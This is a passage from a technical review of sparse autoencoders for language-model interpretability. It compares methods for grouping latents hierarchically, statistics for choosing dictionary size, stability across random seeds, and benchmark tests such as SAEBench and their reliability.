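A typical family had five to seven latents. In the astrophysics dictionary with 3,072 latents and 16 active, a parent and child fired together about 11 times as often as two children of the same parent, as expected in a hierarchy with separate branches. In the dictionary with 9,216 latents and 64 active, the ratio was about 7. For computer science, it was 2.4 in the smallest dictionary and 1.2 in the largest, where two children fired together almost as often as a parent and child. Only 23 to 41 per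 cent of latents belonged to a family that a language model could describe well.

The threshold of 0.1 is strict for an average latent, which in the smallest dictionaries fires on about 0.5 per cent of abstracts. But a latent that fires on a tenth of all abstracts would pass the threshold with almost every other latent by chance, and so would look like a parent. Cao and colleagues found the same problem with their very frequent latent.

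Absorption is a more basic limit on the method. If the latent for words starting with S stays off whenever the latent for "short" fires, co-activation can't link the two. If a general concept has split completely, the dictionary has no parent latent to find. Grouping after training is therefore most reliable in dictionaries that have kept their general latents.

### Clusters of latents and the return of K

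Clustering methods can group latents as well as activations. For example, running k-means on the decoder directions requires only the SAE's weights. $K$ must still be chosen. With 65,536 latents, $K = 1{,}000$ gives groups of about 66 latents on average, and $K = 100$ gives groups of about 655. Trying another $K$ takes little compute compared with training another SAE, but it cannot add a concept that the dictionary lacks.

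Grouping latents by firing pattern may work better than grouping them by decoder direction, as it did in the Llama dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues studied. Clustering also puts each latent in only one group, which doesn't suit latents with several components, such as the one for Einstein.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, group latents by meaning instead. They had GPT-5-mini write a short explanation for each of 36,864 latents from an SAE for the small language model SmolLM2, and turned each explanation into a vector. Their tool, Concept Explorer, draws these vectors as a map with several levels. Each higher level keeps some of the latents as landmarks, selected by how often random walks between similar explanations visit them. The user sets the number of landmarks, and more landmarks give a finer map. One landmark represented 20 latents,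 which split on the level below into programming symbols, placeholders and list separators.

The evidence for this tool is a single case study. The map also depends on the wording of the explanations, so two latents with similar explanations end up close together even if they do different things in the network, and a poor explanation puts a latent in the wrong place.

Grouping latents by their effect on the output would avoid this dependence on words, but a latent may not have one stable effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B's activations in many contexts and measured how this changed the scores of all possible next tokens. In both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs, few latents changed the scores in one consistent direction. Latents tied to facts, such as the country a city belongs to,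 more often had effects that varied along a few directions. Latents involved in copying or following a rule given in the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

A latent that helps copy a word raises the score of whichever word is being copied from the context. Its average effect over many contexts might therefore resemble none of its individual effects, and clustering latents by average effect would assign it to a cluster almost arbitrarily. Clustering by effect seems better suited to latents that represent facts, though even for these a single vector per latent would usually lose some of the variation in effects across contexts.

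### What counts as a level

The word "level" refers to something different in each method:

| Method | What determines a latent's level | Can a child fire alone? | Sizes the user sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matryoshka SAE | The shortest prefix that contains it | Yes | Prefix lengths |
| Muchane and colleagues | Whether it is a parent or a sublatent | No | Number of parents, sublatents per parent |
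| Tree SAE | Its layer and its parent | No, unless it hangs from the root | Latents per layer |
| Matching pursuit | The round in which it is chosen, which varies by input | Yes | Dictionary size, number of rounds |
| Feature families | How often it fires, compared with latents that fire alongside it | Yes | Link threshold, number of rounds |
| Concept Explorer | The highest map on which it is a landmark | Yes | Landmarks per map |

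None of these directly measures how general a concept is. In a Matryoshka or Tree SAE, a latent reaches an early level by removing a lot of reconstruction error, and how much it removes depends on how common and how strong its feature is. A very narrow latent, such as one for the single word "the", could therefore sit in the first prefix. "Marsupial" is more general than "kangaroo", but both are rare and could end up in the last group. Families rank latents by frequency, so they have the same bias. A latent's place in an early prefix is better evidence that a small dictionary would keep it than that its concept is abstract.

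SAEs may not need special training to learn several levels of detail. Peng and colleagues got the best matches for both general and specific concepts from their two largest ordinary SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents with 128 active at a time. They also extend their theorem on small dictionaries to data in which a parent feature is active whenever its child is. Bussmann and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs with at most 65,536 latents, and measured the absorption rate of 0.49 with only 40 active. Token activations may also need larger dictionaries than vectors for whole texts. Training ordinary SAEs with several hundred thousand latents, and more active at a time, on Gemma would show whether their general latents recover without nesting.

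## Choosing the size from the data

Every method described so far, even those that learn several levels at once, requires the user to set at least one size. Statisticians have long tried to infer the number of clusters from unlabelled data alone, and SAE researchers have tried similar ideas for dictionary size. These approaches work best when the data contain well-separated groups or a short list of features, and it is uncertain whether a language model's activations contain either.

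### Statistics for the cluster count

Four statistics are in common use, and three of them are easy to compare on data with a known answer. Take the points on a line in three equal groups of width 1, centred at 0, 10 and 20. For a large sample, the values are:

| Clusters | Squared error | Silhouette | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.8 | – | −0.597 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 0.73 | −0.601 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.97 | 3.89 |
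| 4 | 0.063 | 0.85 | 3.60 |

One way to find the elbow of the error curve without judging by eye is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and take the $K$ at which the curve lies farthest below it. The answer still depends on the range of $K$ tried. This rule correctly gives 3 when $K$ runs from 1 to 10, but gives 2 when $K$ runs from 1 to 4.

The silhouette compares an activation's own cluster with the next nearest one. If $a$ is its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, its score is

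$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The user chooses the $K$ with the highest average score, which is 3 here. In many dimensions the scores become very small. Suppose two clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 768 independent dimensions, and their centres are 10 apart. The boundary halfway between them is five standard deviations from either centre, so almost no activation is on the wrong side. But two members of the same cluster are typically 39.2 apart and two members of different clusters 40.4 apart, which gives a silhouette of only 0.03. The right $K$ may still score highest, but by a small margin. This may be one reason Dalvi and colleagues got no reliable answer from the silhouette on BERT. Computing the exact score also requires the distance between every pair of activations, which is about 410 billion distances for the 906,000 words that Hawasly and colleagues clustered.

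Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie proposed the gap statistic in 2001. It compares the clustering error $W_K$ with the error on reference data that have no clusters, usually points spread evenly over the same range:

$$\text{Gap}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log W_K] - \log W_K$$

The gap is largest at three clusters, but the original rule chooses the smallest $K$ whose gap is at least the gap at $K+1$ minus a margin for sampling error. In the example, the gap does not rise from one cluster to two, so the rule chooses $K=1$ and misses all three groups.

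Unlike the silhouette, the gap statistic can return a single cluster, which is useful if the data may have no groups. But it treats any departure from the reference as evidence of clusters. For activations on a circle, which has one dimension, the error falls as $1/K^2$ for large $K$, while for reference points that fill the surrounding square it falls as $1/K$. The gap therefore grows as $\log K$ without limit, even though the circle has no natural division into clusters.

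The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) applies to models that give each activation a probability, such as Gaussian mixtures. For a model with $p$ fitted parameters, $n$ activations and a maximum likelihood of $\hat{L}$, it is

$$\text{BIC} = p \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

and the lowest value wins. An extra component must therefore raise the log-likelihood by more than half its number of parameters times $\ln n$. For 210,000 BERT activations of 768 numbers, a component with an unrestricted covariance matrix adds 296,065 parameters and has to raise the average log-likelihood per activation by about 8.6. A component with a single width adds 770 parameters and needs a rise of only 0.022. The $K$ that BIC selects can therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the clusters.

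The number of components BIC selects also depends on the amount of data. For data on a line, each component has three parameters. Suppose adding one improves the fit by 0.01 per activation. With 1,000 activations the total gain is 10, just short of the 10.4 needed to include the component. With 100,000 the gain is 1,000, well above the 17.3 needed. The three groups in the example are flat rather than bell-shaped, so with enough data BIC will assign several components to each.

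### Stability under resampling

Another approach is to choose the $K$ that gives the most consistent clusters. The user clusters two random samples with the same $K$, assigns a common set of activations to both sets of centroids, and counts the pairs of activations that are together in one clustering but apart in the other. The user repeats this many times for each candidate $K$ and chooses the one with the least disagreement.

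von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews the theory behind this popular method. She treats an idealised k-means, which always finds the lowest possible error, separately from the actual algorithm, which can stop at a worse solution. For the idealised version, stability need not single out the right $K$. Given enough data, it returns the same clusters every time if one clustering has a lower error than all others, whether or not $K$ is the number of groups. Disagreement persists only when several clusterings tie.

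With the three equal groups, $K = 2$ is unstable because merging the first two groups is exactly as good as merging the last two. If the third group is at 30 instead of 20, the tie disappears and every large sample merges the groups at 0 and 10, so $K = 2$ is stable even though there are three groups. $K = 4$ also becomes stable if one group is slightly wider than the others, because k-means then always splits that group. Points spread evenly along a line have no groups, but $K = 2$ is still stable for them, with the boundary in the middle.

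The actual algorithm adds instability through its random starting points. When $K$ is too large, the extra centroid may start in a different group each time and stay there, so large values tend to look unstable. Values that are too small can still look stable. One remedy is to require that no cluster can itself be divided stably. With groups at 0, 10 and 30, this rules out two clusters, because the cluster containing 0 and 10 splits the same way every time. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) bases its criterion on a trade-off of this kind.

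### Description length

The error curve doesn't help much with choosing the size of an SAE either. A larger dictionary can contain a smaller one plus latents that never fire, so the lowest achievable error can't rise with size. For SAEs trained on GPT-2 activations, the error was still falling at 98,304 latents. In many other kinds of model, error on new data starts to rise when the model is too large. This is a weak check for SAEs, because they usually train on hundreds of millions of activations or more, and few of these are used twice.

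The measure that Ayonrinde and colleagues used to decide between separate and combined latents also gives a rule for dictionary size. They imagine sending activations to someone else, who receives the decoder once and then a code for each activation. With $B$ bits for the strength of each active latent, the code for one activation needs at most about

$$L0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

bits, because naming one of $m$ latents takes $\log_2 m$ bits. They compare three ways of describing an activation from GPT-2, with 7 bits for each strength:

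| Description | Active units | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| The activation's own 768 numbers | 768 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

For the last row, the paper gives 13,993 bits, which comes from multiplying the two kinds of bits instead of adding them, as the formula requires. The SAE has the shortest description either way, but its margin over the third method is much smaller than the paper suggests. The comparison also favours the SAE because its reconstruction explains only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

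These figures leave out the decoder. At 8 bits per number, the SAE's decoder takes about 154 million bits, as many as the codes for about 109,000 tokens, which is negligible for a dataset of a billion tokens. But leaving out the decoder hides the main reason to reject the third method, which would need more than $10^{601}$ decoder directions.

In the formula, doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active latent. A dictionary of 50,000 latents is therefore better than the one of 25,000 only if it reaches the same error with at most 62 active latents instead of 65. Under this rule, a larger dictionary can at least score worse than a smaller one, which doesn't happen when they are compared by reconstruction error.

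Minimising description length may still lead to very large dictionaries. According to the scaling formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, 16,384 latents with 128 active reach the same error as 131,072 latents with about 28 active. Describing an activation takes up to 2,688 bits with the smaller dictionary and about 670 with the larger. A million latents would need only about 12 active, or roughly 340 bits, although the formula is an extrapolation at that size. On these figures, description length gives no reason to stop at any of the three sizes.

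To apply the rule, Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum reconstruction error, train a range of SAEs that stay within it, and round the latents' strengths as coarsely as the maximum allows. They then add up the entropy of each latent's rounded strengths and choose the SAE with the lowest total. The entropy is more exact than the formula because it accounts for frequent latents taking fewer bits to name than rare ones.

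One test of this used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a maximum squared error of 0.015 and about 5 bits per strength. In narrow SAEs with many active latents, the latents were small fragments of digits, and most of the bits went to recording their strengths. In wide SAEs with few active latents, the latents looked like whole digits from the dataset, and most of the bits went to identifying which latents were active. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents were pen strokes that several digits could share.

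This result is encouraging because the criterion includes nothing about strokes. Ayonrinde and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on synthetic data in which an entropy-based measure changed direction at the correct number of features. But MNIST images are much simpler than language model activations, and the selected size depends on the maximum error allowed. Allowing more error usually gives a smaller dictionary or fewer active latents, so the method replaces the choice of size with a choice of maximum error, which may be easier to justify.

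The choice of code also affects the description length. If 20 per cent of inputs contain an animal and 5 per cent contain a bird, separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.896 bits per input. A code that records whether the animal is a bird only when an animal is present takes 0.884. The saving is small here, but a dictionary with many nested concepts could rank differently under the two codes.

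### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

An early proposal was to look for latents that reappear when the size changes. It comes from work in 2022 by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, published as Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Conjecture is an AI safety company). They made synthetic activations from known features and found that a simple autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover them. To measure recovery, they used the mean maximum cosine similarity between the learned dictionary $D$ and the true one $D'$:

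$$\text{MMCS}(D, D') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

A language model's features aren't known, so for $D'$ they used a larger dictionary trained on the same activations. The idea is that two dictionaries of different sizes are unlikely to share a direction unless it reflects something in the data.

A follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, tried this on a tiny language model with 64 neurons in the layer under study. The results were much closer to those for synthetic data than the results of the first attempt on a language model had been. They suggested, very tentatively, that the layer had at least 512 features. The researchers dropped a second measure, based on the training loss, because it barely differed between full and partial recovery.

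*[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* reports that the individual similarities behind this average have two peaks, one near 0.3 and the other near 1. An average of 0.65 could mean that half of the latents reappear almost exactly and the other half don't reappear at all. The post's speculative explanation is that the latents that reappear are real features and the rest are dead latents or noise.

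Later results make that reading doubtful. The latent for "make sure" had no close match in a smaller dictionary, yet adding it there lowered the error. Narrow latents produced by splitting can also have low similarity to the broad latent they came from. The score also depends on the direction of the comparison, as Bussmann and Leask point out. Comparing a dictionary of two perpendicular latents with one that contains the same two and two more at right angles to them gives a score of 1, while the reverse comparison gives 0.5. A small dictionary whose latents all also appear in larger ones will score well even if it leaves out most of the features, so a high score does not show that the dictionary is large enough.

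### A count that levels off

If the number of features found stops growing as the dictionary grows, the point where it stops is a natural choice of size. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found such a plateau in its small parity networks, provided the L1 penalty was strong enough.

The count in this test is not a number of latents. The paper divides each latent's total strength over the sample by the total for all latents, which gives a share $p_i$, and computes

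$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If 100 latents have equal shares, $F$ is 100. If one of four equal latents splits into two halves, $F$ rises from 4 to about 4.76, so splitting increases the count. But rare latents contribute very little. If 100 equal latents are joined by 100 more that together have 1 per cent of the total strength, $F$ rises only from 100 to about 106.

$F$ can therefore plateau while a dictionary continues to find rare features. This matters for language models, where most of the latents a larger dictionary adds are rare. In one layer of the small model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents fired at least once, but $F$ was only 5,600.

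The paper tested the measure on synthetic networks, where it correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights. No such reference values are available for a language model, and choosing the penalty because it produces a plateau would be circular.

### Repeated runs with different seeds

Seed stability can be measured without known features or a second dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Their main test used a layer of Pythia-160M, a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it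 the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B (2024), with 131,072 latents, 30 per cent were shared. The two results come from different models as well as different dictionary sizes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. But the overlap did fall when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary for Pythia and kept the other settings fixed. It also fell when more latents were active, and it rose with longer training.

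More runs found more of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an average dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline in this share better than one that reaches zero. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A dictionary large enough to represent an understandable concept can therefore still miss it because of its random initialisation.

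This is far below the 94 per cent that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2. The standard SAEs of Braun and colleagues also agreed well across seeds, even though changing the seed changed the training text too. Both studies used an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the designs directly on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary. For each latent, they estimated the chance that another run contains one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if this chance was at least 95 per cent and unstable if it was at most 5 per cent. In the main experiment, with 96 TopK SAEs, the average chance was about 75 per cent. Some of the results were:

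| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The most stable design has the worst reconstruction. It also uses the penalty that favours absorption and combined latents, and every run could make the same mistakes. For a fixed TopK design, choosing the most stable setting would mean lowering L0, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 is already too low in most SAEs. It would probably also mean a smaller dictionary, since overlap fell with size in Pythia. The high agreement between the 15-latent SAEs for reasoning steps fits this pattern. Von Luxburg's warning about clusters seems to apply to dictionaries too.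 Agreement between runs shows that training strongly favours one solution, which may or may not be the right one.

Disagreement between runs is equally hard to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and lie in much the same part of activation space across runs. They reproduced this with synthetic activations in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with general directions and 20 that all lie in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while each of the 20 had about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. The latents in each run covered the plane, but their directions within it differed between runs. Removing latents from the dictionary would not fix this, because the disagreement comes from how the plane is divided.

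Unstable latents also matter less on average. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and other surface forms. Deleting unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. Longer training lowered the share of latents that were unstable, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

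Stability is more useful for detecting a dictionary that reflects nothing the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly. They also pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, this dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. They still fixed its size, 16,384, beforehand.

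*Archetypal SAE* (2025) responds to instability by changing the dictionary itself. Working with large vision models, it ties each decoder direction to archetypes, which are reference points derived from the data. In the basic form, a direction is a weighted average of archetypes $c_j$:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

This rules out directions far from any actual activation, so separate runs have fewer ways to differ. The user still has to choose the number of directions and, if the archetypes are k-means centroids, the number of centroids. The added stability isn't evidence of better features, since a dictionary that copied a fixed list of archetypes would be identical in every run.

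### Changes in the set of active latents

Latents can also be unreliable within a single SAE. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the latents that fire on a noun still fire when an adjective comes before it. If latents stand for separate properties, "yellow shovel" should activate those for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They built 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives and compared the latents on the noun itself. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's original latents switched off, depending on the layer and the number of adjectives.

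An experiment on synthetic data with 70 known features suggests another criterion for size, though it did not test random seeds. When the dictionary was wide enough, the set of latents for two features together matched the combined sets for each feature alone. One could therefore look for the smallest dictionary in which sets of latents combine this way.

The criterion is harder to apply to language models because the activation on "shovel" can itself change after "yellow". Bolik and colleagues ran the same SAE on earlier layers and found that, in the middle of the network, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active in those layers. The model may have used that information and then removed it, in which case a correct dictionary should lose the latents too. Absorption seems unlikely to be the main cause, since Matryoshka SAEs showed similar losses. TopK SAEs can't pass such a test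 at any size, because a new active latent always displaces another.

### An expansion factor of 16

Few researchers who use SAEs apply all of these checks. *Med-SegLens*, which studies networks that outline brain tumours in scans, is an example of a common approach. It chose 16 latents per activation dimension over 8 and 32, based on reconstruction error, explained variance, the share of dead latents and a judgement of how broad or fragmented the latents looked.

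The evidence supports 16 as a reasonable compromise among three options, but it is weaker evidence that 32 is too large. Dead latents can result from the training method, and the loss given in the paper has no extra term to revive them. The judgement about splitting is also ambiguous, since the paper in one place describes the latents of larger dictionaries as more specific to one concept and in another describes them as excessively fragmented. The successful corrections of tumour outlines came later and used only the chosen size, so they don't show that 8 or 32 would have worked worse.

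Repeated runs would matter most for the paper's main comparison. It matched latents between networks trained on different groups of patients and found that 58.9 per cent were shared between adults and children with tumours, and 36.1 per cent between adults with tumours and healthy people. It treats the rest as specific to one dataset. But Paulo and Belrose found that only 42 per cent of latents were shared between SAEs trained on the same language model with the same data, so some of the unmatched latents may be due only to a different random start. The paper's stability score does not test for this, because it repeats the matching on random subsets of trained dictionaries without retraining them. Some of the latents classed as specific to adults affected the outlines for adults more than the outlines for other patients, which suggests that the distinction is partly real. Without a second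 seed at each expansion factor, it is impossible to say how much of the 41 per cent difference between adults and children comes from the patients and how much from the SAEs.

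## Testing a chosen size against known concepts and tasks

Reconstruction error, description length and agreement between runs depend only on the activations and the dictionaries. Other tests compare a dictionary with information not used to train it, such as the true features of artificial data, the pieces on a chessboard or human labels for texts. These tests often rank sizes differently, and some give good scores to dictionaries whose directions are mostly random.

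### Artificial data and board games

With artificial activations, a researcher can set the dictionary size to the true number of features and see whether training finds them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. Each input had 20 active features on average, and every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

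When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs then explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them very common.

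These percentages give a rare feature the same weight as a common one. An SAE that recovered exactly the most common 8 per cent of features would cover about 55 per cent of all feature occurrences, and one that recovered the most common 43 per cent would cover about 99 per cent. TopK therefore missed much less than its score suggests. The other designs did badly even with the correct size and L0, so a missing concept does not prove that a language model's dictionary is too small. The artificial data were unusually crowded, though, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions. In the same study, the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 80 to 320 latents active in 2,304 dimensions.

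The main dataset in *SynthSAEBench* is closer to what researchers expect of language. It has 16,384 features with very uneven frequencies, and 10,880 of them belong to trees in which a child can occur only with its parent. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, too few for every feature to have its own. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of this size, with five designs and seven values of L0, to find out which benchmark scores rise with the true quality of an SAE. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The experiment can't show which size is best, because all 35 SAEs had the same size.

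Board games make it possible to test dictionaries on a real trained network whose features are partly known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used language models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. The models' input is only the moves, but these determine the position of every piece, so the researchers could check latents against facts such as "there is a knight on F3". They also introduced a training method that improved scores on these checks and on the usual unsupervised measures.

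Chess has six kinds of piece in two colours on 64 squares, which gives 768 combinations, or 736 without pawns on the first and last ranks, where they can never stand. A dictionary with fewer than 736 latents can't have one for each combination. This is a minimum for this list only, and the right size could be much larger if the network also represents threats or openings. The network might also represent pieces by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by colour. A dictionary that recovered this would score badly against a list of white and black pieces.

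### SAEBench

For ordinary language models, the most widely used set of tests comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also tested Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to about a million. There are eight tests:

- Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
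- Automated interpretability has a language model describe a latent and then predict which texts activate it.
- Sparse probing classifies labelled texts using only one, two or five latents.
- Absorption extends the first-letter experiment and also counts partial absorption.
- RAVEL tries to change one attribute of a city or person, such as a city's country, and leave the others alone.
- Unlearning suppresses latents to make the model fail questions about dangerous biology while it still answers other questions.
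- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tries to remove an unwanted signal from a classifier by switching off latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents for one class, such as dentists, and checks whether only the classifier for dentists gets worse.

For SCR, the researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on texts in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then switch off the latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is

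$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on the balanced data. If the biased classifier is right on 60 per cent of texts, a classifier trained without the bias is right on 95 per cent, and switching off the gender latents raises 60 to 74, the score is 0.4.

The scores changed with size as follows:

| Test | Own SAEs, 4,000 to 65,000 latents | Gemma Scope, 16,000 to 1 million |
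| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Better |
| Sparse probing | Little difference | Depends on the layer |
| Absorption | Worse | Worse |
| SCR | Worse for most designs | Worse |
| TPP | Worse for most designs | Worse |
| Unlearning | – | Depends on the layer |

Matryoshka SAEs were again the main exception. Their SCR scores generally improved with size, and their absorption got only slightly worse. On Pythia-160M, however, they had no advantage on SCR, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts only weakly.

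Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, so the larger ones may have been less fully trained. In dictionaries of 16,000 latents, most scores were close to their final values after 50 million tokens, but the researchers warn that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training.

The fall in SCR has another possible explanation. If a larger dictionary splits the gender latents, switching off a fixed number of them removes less of the signal. Chanin reports average scores for two Gemma Scope dictionaries that help to check this:

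| Latents switched off | SCR, 16,384 latents | SCR, 65,536 latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

Switching off 20 latents in the larger dictionary works slightly better than switching off the same share, five, in the smaller one. Much of the unwanted signal therefore seems to be spread over more latents rather than mixed with other concepts. But the smaller dictionary's best score (0.410) is higher than the larger one's (0.364), so splitting may not account for the whole difference. The comparison also doesn't control for L0.

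### How far to trust the scores

A difference between two sizes may be too small to mean anything. Chanin repeated six of the tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single scores must differ by about $3.93\,s$ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The table applies this to the same two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Sparse probing appears in two versions, the original with five datasets and a later one with 113:

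| Test | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | −0.034 | 0.035 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, five latents | 0.871 | 0.852 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.806 | 0.800 | −0.006 | 0.008 |
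| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | +0.019 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | +0.010 | 0.004 |
| TPP, 500 latents switched off | 0.400 | 0.345 | −0.055 | 0.039 |

The last column is for single runs, but the scores in the table are averages of five, for which Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about $1.5\,s$. All the differences except the zero are therefore probably real for these two SAEs. RAVEL and TPP both test whether a dictionary keeps concepts apart, but the larger dictionary is better on RAVEL and worse on TPP.

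Repeating a test on one SAE also leaves out the variation between training runs. To measure this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with different numbers of nested levels, using three seeds for each. Chanin could confidently tell the variants apart on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, including one-latent probing with five datasets, the best variant was different for each seed. Changing the size may have a larger effect than changing the nesting, but a comparison with one SAE per size can't rule out that the winning size did best by chance.

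SCR and TPP have more serious problems. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would score better than a trained one. On the artificial data, TPP scores with 10 latents did not correlate with the similarity between latents and true features. For SCR, the correlation was +0.65 with 10 latents and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, SCR ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect one that Chanin built from the true features. He recommends against using either test.

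This weakens the case that larger dictionaries separate concepts less well, because much of the evidence comes from SCR and TPP. The absorption scores still support that claim, but Chanin didn't audit the absorption test, which covers only the first letters of words. Sparse probing did better in the audit, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the dictionary could be expected to cover. But its scores leave little room for improvement, since with 16 latents almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, including SAEs whose directions were far from the true ones.

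### One latent or several

If a larger dictionary splits a concept, a classifier should need more latents to detect it. The five datasets cover broad categories such as professions, languages and news topics. On these datasets, using five latents instead of one raises accuracy by 0.115 with the smaller Gemma Scope dictionary and by 0.130 with the larger. A single latent from the larger dictionary also detects the categories less accurately than one from the smaller. Both results are consistent with moderate splitting.

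The 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) hardly show this pattern. The gain from using five latents is 0.043 with the smaller dictionary and 0.037 with the larger. The datasets range from the sport an athlete plays to whether a headline appeared on a front page. Few are likely to match one latent at either size, so splitting can do less damage.

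In the original study, Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to about a million latents. For each dataset, they chose the $k$ latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. Dictionary size had relatively little effect on average performance. Classifiers did better when they used more latents and when the dictionary had a higher L0.

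The study mainly compared these classifiers with ordinary ones trained on the raw activations. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE classifier beat the ordinary one on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets. The researchers then made the task harder by using few examples, very unequal classes or wrong labels, because a dictionary of meaningful latents might help most in those conditions. On average, the SAE classifier did no better than the ordinary one in any of them.

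An SAE classifier beat an ordinary last-token classifier more often when it could use the strongest value of each latent anywhere in the text, instead of only the value on the last token. It then won on 19.6 per cent of a sample of 60 datasets, but on only 8.7 per cent when the ordinary classifier could also draw on the whole text.

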